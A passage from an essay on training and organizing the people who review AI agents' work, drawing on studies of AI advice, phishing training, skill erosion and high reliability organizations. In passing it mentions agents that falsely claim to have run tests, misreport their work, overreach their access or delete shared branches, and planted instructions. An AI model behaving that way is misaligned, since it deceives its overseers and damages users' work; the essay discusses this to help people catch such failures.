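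The doctors given only sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3%. Both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered scores on the other three by about 23 points. After statistical adjustment, the overall gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). Using ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to an NEJM Clinician summary.

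Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show what effect the course had. Untrained doctors might have done much worse. But doctors with 20 hours of AI training were still vulnerable to wrong advice, even with a medical degree, and few companies will give their staff that much AI training.

A smaller experiment did include an untrained group. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school. Nineteen read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The other 17 read only a general introduction. All 36 then saw eight math puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT, and decided whether to use it. Four of the answers were wrong.

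| | Read the lesson | Read the introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 51% | 44% |
| Correct answers rejected | 37% | 19% |
| Difference | 14 points | 25 points |

The increase in wrong answers rejected might have looked like a modest success on its own, but it could easily be due to chance. The increase in correct answers rejected was statistically significant. The lesson seems to have made students more suspicious of all answers, without helping them tell good ones from bad.

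The students also had trouble with the puzzles themselves. Of the 69 times they rejected a wrong answer, they then chose the right one 22 times, little better than guessing among the four options left. Rejecting a harmful action stops it even if the reviewer can't say what is wrong. But a reviewer who rejects actions on suspicion alone will also reject a lot of harmless work, and will probably come under pressure to stop.

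This is weak evidence against AI literacy in general, because the sample was small and students spent only about four minutes on the text. Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which short texts did reduce reliance on wrong advice. They also cite a study in which clinicians "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely than extremely familiar ones to choose the treatment the AI favored. The two groups may differ in other ways, but the finding is a reason not to dismiss knowledge of AI altogether.

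### Warnings

A warning is the cheapest form of training. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings. Participants imagined they were doctors and classified made-up tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 samples and was always wrong about the ten samples of one type. The table shows how often participants misclassified that type while the AI was on.

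| Experiment | Warning | Errors with the warning | Errors without it | Errors with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people) | 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| 3 (243 people) | Same as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The first two experiments look encouraging. In the first, the wording may also have mattered. A group who learned that 80% of the recommendations were correct made errors 20% of the time, although that rate wasn't reliably different from that of either of the other two groups.

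The third experiment repeated the second with almost identical instructions, and the warning gave no significant protection while the AI was on. The task was easy enough that an added group, who worked without the AI, had an error rate of only 4%. People who had read the warning and had the AI's help made eight times as many errors as that group, so lack of skill doesn't explain the result.

Urging people more strongly to be skeptical may not work either. TRR 318, a research center at Paderborn University, describes two image classification experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which the AI's advice got worse over time. Calls for distrust didn't improve people's performance and tended to reduce it. A warning is easy to add, so a company might as well display one, but it shouldn't treat the warning as a reason to give an agent more access.

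### Developers who know about incidents

Hearing about real incidents might make people more careful than a general warning does. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading secrets. They also asked whether the developers knew of any security or privacy incidents or worrying practices involving agents.

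Of the 147 developers who knew of at least one, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported knowing of none.

Frequency and length of use explain little of this difference. People who work with agents all day probably hear about more incidents and also have more prompts to get through, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long each developer had used agents. They also adjusted for recruitment method. The odds of often approving without close review were about 3.0 times as high among developers who knew of incidents before the adjustment, and 2.8 times as high after it (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8).

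The adjustment leaves other explanations open. The survey didn't measure how many prompts each developer sees, which could be ten a day for one and 200 for another even if both have used agents daily for a year. It also can't show whether the knowledge or the habit came first. Some developers may know about an incident because their own careless approval caused it. Others may be more willing to admit what they do. A quick approval can also be reasonable when the action is familiar and low-risk.

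The survey therefore suggests that knowing about incidents isn't enough to make people careful, though it doesn't show that learning about them makes people careless. Concern didn't seem to be enough either. About 62% of developers were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, but the more concerned developers were no more likely than others to use safeguards such as restricting an agent's access. For six of the seven action types, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving more without close review than other developers did.

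Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four types of risky action without a close look. These included destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Careful people may also be more likely to read diffs, but a company can at least teach and require diff reading, which is harder to do with concern.

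### Practice at catching errors

A school workshop built around practice had better results than the Estonian lesson. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) covers 116 French pupils aged about 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how AI models work and fail, and pupils worked through examples in small groups. They predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer, then revised the prompt or asked further questions.

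Two days later, all 116 pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems unlike the workshop examples. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a suggested prompt that was complete | 74% | 79% |
| Used a suggested prompt that was incomplete | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59% | 28% |
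| Average score for the final answers | 11.4 out of 20 | 10.3 out of 20 |

The pupils who attended seem to have become more selective as well as more suspicious, since they used complete prompts nearly as often as those who didn't attend. However, the difference between the workshop's effects on the two kinds of prompt wasn't statistically significant. The pupils who attended also got better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

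The school assigned whole classes to the workshop according to the timetable, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and nobody checked whether the benefits lasted beyond two days. The gain in final scores was also small. Even so, the pupils changed what they did, and the obvious difference from the Estonian lesson is that these pupils had practiced.

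Feedback may be important to practice. Programmers in the silent defect experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did much better after seeing their first results, though familiarity with the tasks could also explain this. A company could provide feedback fairly cheaply by asking reviewers to make decisions on past agent failures before telling them what happened.

### Phishing training at a hospital system

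Pupils in a classroom and volunteers in a laboratory have little to do besides the task they are given. Security training is a better guide to what happens at work, because companies have spent years teaching staff to spot phishing, the use of deceptive messages to get people to click harmful links or give away passwords. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed an eight-month experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The employer sent each of them a fake phishing email about once a month, using ten different emails in all.

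Staff who had completed the required annual security course in the past month clicked on the fake links about as often as those who hadn't taken it for more than a year. This comparison wasn't randomized, but it covers a large group and controls for which email people received.

The employer also trained people at the moment they clicked. It randomly assigned staff to one of four versions of a training page or to a control group that saw only an error message. On average, the click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower in the groups with training. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy.

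The effect was small partly because staff hardly looked at the training. They completed only 24% of sessions, and more than half ended within ten seconds. The training was also shown only to people who clicked, typically about 10% of staff in any one exercise. Many of the rest needed it too, since 56% of all staff clicked at least once during the eight months.

The interactive versions, which asked people questions about an example email, had more promising results. People who finished an interactive session were about 19% less likely to click on a later email than people who received one but didn't finish it. The exercise probably taught some people something. If the difference arose only because more careful employees were more likely to finish, people who finished a page of plain text should also have done better than those who left it early, but they did not.

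Training could help more with checking an agent than with reading email, because a company can make checking part of someone's job and set aside time for it, whereas a nurse deals with email between other duties. But a programmer who answers permission prompts in the middle of a task is in much the same position as the nurse. The effects of training may also fade. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people's scores on security quizzes returned to their starting level within four or five months, and one in which the benefit was gone after a month.

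### Skill in the work

Skill at the task is more clearly linked to catching errors than knowledge of AI is, though most of the evidence is correlational. In the silent defect experiment, the six people who rated themselves as beginners in Python fixed 17% of the defects, the 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39%, and the seven advanced ones fixed 57%. The beginner and advanced groups are too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the trend is statistically significant. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

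Radiologists show a similar pattern. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
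|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

When the AI was right, the three groups performed almost identically. Experience made a large difference only when the AI was wrong, so a manager who judged reviewers by their overall accuracy with a usually reliable system would have seen little benefit from experience. Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI was wrong.

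Skill with AI can be a misleading qualification for reviewing an agent's work. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports a study in which people who used ChatGPT overestimated their performance, and those with more AI literacy overestimated it by more. Enthusiasts who volunteer as reviewers may therefore be too confident in their reviews. A safer test is whether a reviewer could have done the work themselves.

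### Whether using AI wears the skill away

If catching errors depends on skill in the work, handing the work to an agent could gradually erode the skills of the people who check it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that industrial operators who no longer run a process by hand lose the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said much the same about AI: "my coding skills are getting rusty."

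*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments, with 1,222 participants in total, on how AI help affects people's unaided work in the short term. In the first, people solved 15 fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant for the first 12 and then lost it without warning. That group solved 57% of the last three problems and skipped 20%, compared with 73% solved and 11% skipped among people who had worked alone throughout.

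This gap is probably an overestimate. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the AI could pass by copying its answers. A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand without help. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%, which was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not. Liu and colleagues report the same general pattern in a third experiment, on reading comprehension.

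How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. The groups had scored similarly on the test beforehand, but they chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may come from their motivation.

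Ten minutes is too short for people to forget fractions. Part of the gap probably reflects practice that the AI users missed, since the other group had just solved the earlier problems by hand. Participants' pay also didn't depend on their answers, so they had little reason to keep trying once they lost access to the AI. That loss of persistence is still relevant to staff who check agents' work, because finding a silent defect takes time and effort. Someone who has had an agent solve problems all morning may be less inclined to work through its code in the afternoon, although nobody in these experiments was checking an agent's work.

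Vicente and Matute also found that using an AI can harm people's later judgment, because they learn its mistakes. In their third experiment, after the AI was switched off, participants who had used it without a warning still misclassified 24% of the samples it had been wrong about, compared with 6% for people who had never used it. Those who had seen the warning misclassified 15%, which wasn't reliably different from either group. A reviewer who has accepted an agent's way of doing something for months may likewise come to think it's correct.

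There is little evidence over longer periods. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people were better at identifying false items while talking to an AI, but their accuracy without it declined over four weeks. The researchers suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue may explain part of the decline. Studies this short can't show how much skill a programmer loses after years of delegating.

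In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they sometimes worked without an agent to understand a problem deeply or practice a skill. A company that relies on its programmers to check agents has good reason to give them time for this, even if the agent would be faster.

### Choosing reviewers and checking the training

Who reviews the work probably matters more than the training course. For important work, the reviewer should be someone who has done the same kind of work without an agent and still does so occasionally. Years of using agents don't replace that experience. If nobody available has the skill, the company should train someone to do the work without an agent or not use an agent for it.

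Reviewers still need to know some things about AI, such as that an agent may claim to have run tests when it hasn't. A short explanation of how the company's own agent has failed should cover most of this. The rest of the time is better spent practicing on real examples, including plenty of harmless ones, so that people learn to distinguish misbehavior from harmless actions and don't simply refuse more. They should decide on each example and then immediately learn whether they were right. This combination is a reasonable guess based on the school workshop, the feedback in the silent defect experiment and the interactive phishing exercises, but none of those studies tested it on people who review agents for a living.

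To find out whether training worked, a company needs to compare trained reviewers with similar people who haven't been trained yet. The simplest way is to pick at random who trains first and test both groups on the same examples. Comparing results from before and after a course can be very misleading. If UC San Diego Health had sent the vacation email before a course and the password email afterwards, clicks would have fallen from about 31% to 2% even if nobody had learned anything.

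The company should record how many harmful actions each group stops and how many harmless ones it refuses, then repeat the comparison a few months later. Asking people how much they learned is a poor substitute. The Estonian students who read the lesson felt better informed about how to use ChatGPT. In the French school, pupils' questionnaire answers about AI and about their own thinking were almost unrelated to their scores.

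Small companies will struggle to measure small improvements from training. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,100 people in each group to detect a difference of five percentage points reliably. With 20 reviewers in each group and one harmful example per person, a result of 12 catches against eight could easily be due to chance. Giving each reviewer many examples helps, but a company with 40 reviewers can still confirm only a large effect. Until it confirms one, it should set its agents' access as if the training had made no difference.

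## Building a culture in which people report and stop failures

A trained person who notices that an agent is about to delete shared branches still has to be willing to stop it and tell someone. They may hesitate because stopping the agent could needlessly delay a colleague's work, and reporting a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but didn't) could mean admitting they almost approved it. Whether people speak up depends partly on their team's culture, meaning what members expect of one another and how they treat someone who raises a problem. Much of the research on such cultures concerns high reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations with far fewer accidents than the danger would suggest.

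### What researchers saw on aircraft carriers

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that seemed bound to have disasters but rarely did. They chose US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system, and the power company Pacific Gas and Electric, which ran the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They relied on intensive case studies. Roberts explains in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value because researchers need to know the basics of what is going on before they can use them.

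*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes flight operations observed aboard two aircraft carriers under four captains. Aircraft landed on a short, moving deck among fuel and live weapons, and many of the crew were about 20 years old. The ships had a strict formal hierarchy, but during flight operations even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck had "not only the authority but the obligation" to suspend flying if they saw danger, without asking a superior. Officers might later review or criticize the decision, but they didn't penalize a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulated one who was right.

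The crew also checked one another's work constantly. Cables across the deck catch each landing aircraft, and sailors set four engines to match its weight and speed. As many as a dozen people in different parts of the ship might be listening while others called out and repeated the settings. Experienced listeners reacted almost instantly to any departure from the expected routine. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 of these landings on the carrier Enterprise, which required about a million engine settings, with no recorded case of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew estimated that the entire fleet had made perhaps six or seven such serious errors in 20 years.

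These figures show how rarely a wrong setting caused serious harm, but not how often the listeners caught one, because the Navy didn't document errors that somebody corrected in time. Sailors might have made ten wrong settings in a million, which would have left the listeners little to do, or 10,000, which would mean the listeners were superb. A company that records only the damage its agents cause also can't tell whether the agents rarely make errors or its staff catch most of them.

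Almost the whole crew changed every 40 months. Rochlin and colleagues came to credit this turnover with much of the ship's reliability, though they had expected it to be a weakness. Nearly everyone was teaching and learning at once, newcomers questioned old methods, and long-serving petty officers carried knowledge from ship to ship. The training took time that the Navy could not safely cut. When one carrier lost two weeks of preparation to save money, its crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, which visibly raised the risks to people and equipment.

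### Five principles for a team running agents

In 1999 Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld condensed this research into five principles. Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability* says they explained what people in these organizations do from moment to moment, whereas earlier work had listed the conditions those people worked under. The last column lists ways a team could apply each principle to agents.

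| Principle | Meaning | Practice for a team running agents |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat small faults and near misses as warnings | Log every near miss, including harmful actions that someone refused in time |
| Reluctance to simplify | Distrust the first explanation | Before blaming "a model error," check for a vague request, a planted instruction and excessive access |
| Sensitivity to operations | Know what is happening now | Keep a current list of running agents, what each can reach and who is responsible for it |
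| Commitment to resilience | Prepare to contain and repair failures | Rehearse stopping an agent, cancelling its passwords and restoring deleted work |
| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank | Let anyone halt an agent, and let whoever knows the affected system decide when to restart it |

A near-miss log needs to record only what the person asked for, what the agent was about to do, and how somebody noticed. The last is probably the most useful. Suppose a programmer is about to approve a branch deletion and stops only because they happen to recognize a colleague's name in the list. The team learns that the catch depended on luck, and that the approval prompt should show who last worked on each branch.

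In AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich summarizes how high reliability organizations work. They circulate reports widely, in the hope that someone with the right knowledge will see them, and they treat an absence of near misses as a sign that people aren't looking hard enough. So if a busy team's log stays empty for a month, somebody should read a sample of the agents' records.

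If a team allows anyone to halt an agent, it also needs a stop control that works for people other than the user. It should decide beforehand what state a stopped agent leaves its work in, because an agent halted halfway through moving a database could leave both copies incomplete. Halting an agent is usually much less disruptive than suspending flights at sea, so a company has even less reason than the Navy to punish false alarms.

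People outside the team can have useful expertise, as the student did in the AISI incident. A company is more likely to hear their warnings if it gives customers and other departments an obvious place to send them.

Timothy Vogus, a management professor at Vanderbilt University, says that reluctance to simplify tends to score lowest of the high reliability principles in his hospital surveys (Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025, *In Conversation with Timothy Vogus about High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles*). He suggests that medical training teaches people to rule explanations out, and that time pressure discourages them from keeping several in mind. Programmers working to a deadline probably also find it hard to consider several explanations.

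### Fewer reported errors in hospitals

Hospitals provide better evidence than carriers on whether these practices matter, because researchers can compare many similar units that follow them to different degrees. In *The Safety Organizing Scale*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) surveyed 1,685 nurses in 125 units of 13 Catholic hospitals in the United States. The nurses rated nine statements about their unit from 1 to 7, such as "We talk about mistakes and ways to learn from them." The researchers averaged the answers for each unit, then counted the medication errors and patient falls reported over the next six months in the 94 units that supplied this data.

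Units with higher scores reported fewer of both. *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007) repeated the analysis of medication errors on 78 units from the same hospital system, this time adjusting for the number of beds. *High Reliability Organization (HRO) Principles and Patient Safety* (Vogus, Lee and Mossburg, 2025) cites a 2016 study by Vogus and Dawn Iacobucci.

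| Units studied | Medication errors for each extra point on the scale | Falls for each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| 94 units | 49% fewer | 47% fewer |
| 78 units, adjusted for number of beds | 29% fewer | Not analyzed |
| The 2016 study | 25% fewer | 37% fewer |

A full point is a big difference, because the standard deviation of scores across the 78 units was only 0.35 points, meaning most units were within about a third of a point of the average. In the analysis that adjusted for beds, a 0.35-point difference was associated with about 11% fewer medication errors. That is a little over one error in six months for the average unit, which reported 12 in that time.

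Adjusting for the number of beds may explain part of the drop from 49% to 29%, because larger units have more chances for error and their nurses also gave lower scores. The 95% confidence interval for the 29% runs from 8% to 46%, so the true association could be quite small.

None of this proves that the practices prevented errors, because nobody assigned units to adopt them, and a well-run unit may both follow them and have other advantages that the researchers didn't measure. About half of the nurses didn't answer, though the researchers found no sign that this skewed the results. Vogus wrote or co-wrote all three studies and the review that cites the latest one.

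In the 78-unit analysis, higher scores on the scale were more strongly associated with fewer errors in units where most patients were on care pathways, which are standard plans for treating a condition. Units with high scores and widespread use of pathways had about three fewer reported errors than similar units that used pathways less. Discussing mistakes may help more when a team has an agreed way of working to compare them with. For an agent team, this could be a standard procedure for deleting shared data.

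A different group, Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), found weaker results in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*. Across 25 pediatric organizations, they found no association between an organization's overall high-reliability score and serious harm (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 1.05). A better score for safety culture alone was associated with less harm (odds ratio 0.63, 95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.95), but they tested several scores, so a single significant result could be due to chance. With only 25 organizations, they also couldn't rule out a modest benefit from high-reliability practices as a whole.

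### Why better teams may report more errors

Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson, which found that hospital units whose nurses rated their manager's coaching more highly had higher detected rates of drug errors, with a correlation of 0.74. Edmondson had expected well-led units to make fewer errors. Medical investigators identified errors in eight units across two hospitals for six months, using patient charts, visits and confidential reports. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days.

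Edmondson suspected that nurses in those units were more willing to reveal errors, rather than making more of them. A second researcher, who knew neither the error rates nor the survey answers, watched the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. The correlation between coaching and errors was 0.79 for errors investigators knew of only through voluntary reports, but 0.31, and not statistically significant, for errors that also showed up in charts.

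With eight units, these correlations are very uncertain, and Edmondson acknowledged that the data couldn't separate actual errors from detected ones. But the problem she identified applies to any count that depends on people reporting problems. Suppose two teams each have 20 cases of agents overreaching in a quarter, and one reports 16 while the other reports four. A manager who compares the counts will praise the team that hides its problems, and both teams will learn to report less.

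The hospital studies by Vogus and Sutcliffe have the same weakness because they used reported errors. Vogus and Sutcliffe cite earlier research in which reporting systems captured only 5% to 15% of medication errors. They respond that nurse managers rated quality of care lower in units that reported more errors, which we wouldn't expect if the counts reflected only openness. This is some reassurance, but managers' ratings may themselves depend on how many reports they have received. In the analysis of 78 units, each extra point of trust in the manager went with about 22% more reported errors, after adjusting for the practices on the scale, which Edmondson's explanation would account for.

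Researchers can therefore cite a fall in reported errors as a success, while managers can cite a rise as a sign of openness. Vogus himself says in the 2025 interview that catching more near misses and reporting more errors indicates a safer culture. A company should decide whether it would count a rise or a fall as an improvement before it sees the numbers.

Measuring reporting separately from errors is safer. A company could have someone search a random sample of agent records for overreach, then check how many of those cases staff had already reported. If staff had reported six of the ten cases found, the reporting rate is 60%, whatever the total number of errors. The search will miss some cases too, but staff can't raise the rate by reporting less.

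Openness also varies within an organization. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes Edmondson saying that the differences arose in small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and had a lot to do with particular doctors and nurse managers. A nurse who made an error in a punitive unit described being made to feel "like a two-year-old," while managers in more open units discussed their own mistakes. A company-wide survey average could therefore hide a team whose members are afraid to report that they approved a harmful command.

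### Creating the culture and keeping it

Reliable teams talk about mistakes, but Vogus says in the same interview that the field lacks a clear model and tools for making an unreliable team reliable. He calls this a "fundamental failing in the literature." The carriers and control rooms were already reliable when they were first studied, so researchers did not see how they became reliable. He wants organizations to agree to randomized trials.

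He describes a pediatric intensive care unit whose new leader knew the principles. The leader introduced rounds with staff from different professions and had doctors defer to respiratory therapists on breathing problems. The unit became highly reliable. When the leader left, staff went back to their separate roles and performance fell again. This is a single case, but the reversal makes it a little more persuasive than an improvement alone would be. So a company shouldn't rely on one enthusiastic manager to keep people reporting agent failures. A standing agenda item for near misses is more likely to survive that manager's departure.

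APSF (2003), a newsletter on safety in anesthesia, recounts how the US submarine Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing boat, in part because a sonar operator and a control technician did not question their commanding officer's actions, even though their job descriptions required them to. Writing "anyone may halt an agent" into a policy will likewise do little to help a junior employee stop one while their director is watching it work.

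Some hospitals have adopted the vocabulary of high reliability without much of the practice. Vogus describes staff who took "commitment to resilience" to mean coping with stress as individuals, when it should mean that a team prepares to recover from failures. Vogus and colleagues' review cites a survey of 46 children's hospitals in which 80% described themselves as "approaching high reliability." Someone assessing a company that makes a similar claim about its AI agents should ask to see the last few near misses and what changed after each one.

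### Objections from accident research

Most research on high reliability starts by choosing organizations that seem reliable, as Roberts concedes. If researchers study only successes, they can't tell which practices matter, because failing organizations might have the same ones. Roberts illustrates the problem with a story, probably apocryphal, about an army gun crew in which one man always stood to the side with his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran explained that the man's job had been to hold the horses, which the army no longer used. An observer might have credited the crew's accuracy to this leftover habit and recommended it to other crews.

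The organizations chosen for study have also had failures. The Enterprise ran aground on a rock near San Diego. Roberts lists Pacific Gas and Electric, whose pipeline exploded in San Bruno, California, among her examples of organizations that failed to operate reliably. She responds that the researchers studied parts of larger organizations, such as flight operations, and can't vouch for the rest.

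Prowle, Biedermann and colleagues (2024), in *High Reliability Organisations in a Changing World*, found a similar divide at two European air traffic control providers. They concluded from 17 interviews and 672 documents that staff applied the principles mainly in operations, while departments less closely connected to them worked like ordinary organizations. In a company that uses agents, careful programmers may have no influence over the people who buy the agents or set their access.

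The hospital studies partly answer the objection about choosing successes, because they compare stronger and weaker units. They don't answer a more basic objection from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next before people can intervene. Extra safeguards may not help, because each adds more parts that can interact.

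Perrow also thought no organization could meet the demands of such systems, because complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgment, while tight coupling requires strict central control. The carriers seem to be a counterexample, since they kept a formal hierarchy but let the people on deck make urgent decisions. Still, a long safe record can't prove that an accident isn't coming, especially when such accidents are rare.

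Agents can create both of Perrow's conditions. A deletion that takes a second may break another automated system that depended on the file. But a company can often loosen the coupling, for example by holding deletions for a day before they become permanent or by keeping copies that the agent can't reach. Perrow's argument is a reason to spend money on these measures before culture. A delay also supports a good culture, since a team with a day to object can make better use of what it knows.

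The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He had expected to find high reliability but found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to signal nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and someone drove onto the runway to stop them.

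A defender of high reliability could say that the arrangement worked, because somebody caught the mistake, but Sagan gives more of the credit to luck. The same near miss can support either reading, which is another reason for a log to record how somebody noticed the mistake. Sagan also found that secrecy and the wish to avoid blame kept the military from learning from such events. The alarm also shows that a safeguard can cause danger. A company that has a second agent watch the first should ask what damage the second could do by raising a false alarm.

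### Conditions that agent teams may lack

The organizations in the Berkeley research had advantages that may explain some of their success:

| Condition | In the organizations studied | On a team running agents |
|---|---|---|
| Long training | Carrier crews trained continually; air traffic controllers and power utilities relied on long training and careful selection | Often a short course, or learning by using the agent |
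| Slowly changing equipment | Carriers adopted a new method only after a unit had documented an improvement | A vendor can change the model or its permission rules at short notice |
| Spare staff | Several people were "just watching," and units worked below capacity so they could take over from others | Companies often adopt agents to get more work from the same staff, and nobody may be watching overnight |
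| Failures people could see | Many people heard each engine setting, and a wrong one broke a familiar routine | Silent defects and false reports can pass ordinary checks |

A company has some control over how its reviewers are trained, and many reviewers already have years of experience in the work the agents do. The pace at which agents change is harder to manage. If the vendor allows it, a team can keep using the old version of an agent for high-stakes work until the team has tested the new one on past failures. Even so, what reviewers learned about how the old version behaves may no longer apply after the switch.

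Adding staff costs money and may achieve little. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, notes that high reliability requires extra spending on auditing, testing, training and monitoring, as well as redundant staff and systems. But pairs in the flight simulator caught no more faults than individuals did. Listeners on the aircraft carrier knew one another's jobs and expected to hear particular settings, whereas extra reviewers who receive a copy of an agent's summary have no such expectations to compare it with.

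The last condition in the table is the most serious problem. People can notice departures from a routine only if there is one, and an agent may do the same job differently each time. A team could create a routine for the few actions that matter most. For example, it could require every deletion of a shared branch to go through one script that first shows the whole team the branch names and their owners. Colleagues would soon know what a normal list looks like. This wouldn't reveal a silent defect in finished code, because finding one takes a well-chosen test.

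Agent teams also have some advantages over a carrier crew. Roberts says that high reliability organizations avoid learning by trial and error because the first error might be their last trial. A company can let an agent fail repeatedly in a sandbox, replay the failures and try different safeguards. It can also keep a complete record of the agent's actions, whereas the Navy kept no record of corrected settings. These advantages disappear once the agent can make irreversible changes to a live system.

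### Treating people and AI as one organization

Dietterich argues that the people and the AI together, not just the people, must form a high reliability organization, because AI technology magnifies the effects of human failures. In his AIhub essay he wants AI systems to monitor their own behavior, the team and their surroundings for anomalies, near misses and side effects. They should also detect when a problem exceeds their expertise and pass it to the right person. An AI system that detects overconfidence or fading attention among the staff should be able to halt operations, as a sailor can.

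Some of this looks more practical than it did in 2019, since auto mode's classifier already blocks some agent actions. But agents sometimes misreport their own work, so people or a separate monitor, as well as the agent, should report near misses.

Dietterich also proposes a limit on where to use AI. At 15 public events, face recognition used by the South Wales police flagged 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. He thinks a police force could handle these false alarms safely if staff checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the errors. But an officer whose body camera uses face recognition has no time to check an alarm while confronting a possibly armed person. Training and a good culture at headquarters would not change that, so he argues against using the technology in such confrontations.

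The equivalent for agents is a task in which harm would be complete before anyone could respond. Even excellent reviewers may be unable to protect a live database from an agent that runs overnight with permission to delete it. Dietterich goes further, concluding that organizations should deploy AI only if they maintain high reliability. Taken literally, that would exclude almost every organization. Chassin and Loeb (2013), in *High-Reliability Health Care*, reported that no hospital or health system had achieved consistent excellence throughout its institutions, and hospitals have more experience with deadly errors than most companies that use agents. It seems more reasonable to apply his rule to each kind of access and require the most reliability where an agent could do permanent damage.

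Dietterich offers an argument without experimental evidence. None of the hospital, carrier or air traffic control research measured whether culture helps people catch agent misbehavior, and a percentage for medication errors can't be used as a catch rate for agent failures. A near-miss log and a stop control cost little, so a company can adopt them without waiting for better evidence. But a good culture can justify giving an agent wider access only if the company has checked that its staff notice the failures that access would make possible.

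## Noticing when standards slip

A team can report all its near misses and still come to accept them. The normalization of deviance is the process by which a group gradually comes to accept departures from its own standards because no harm has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the idea in a 1996 study of NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after takeoff in 1986, killing all seven people aboard. On a team that runs agents, this process might begin when a programmer turns off approval prompts for branch deletions during a busy week and, because nothing goes wrong, never turns them back on.

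### How the limit moved

The shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, each a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments against the burning gas. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings. In 1977 a test showed that the joints opened slightly under pressure, when they should have closed. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center recommended a redesign, but Thiokol didn't think the movement would cause serious problems, and the rings stayed as they were.

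The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced what happened once the shuttle was flying. These were the main steps:

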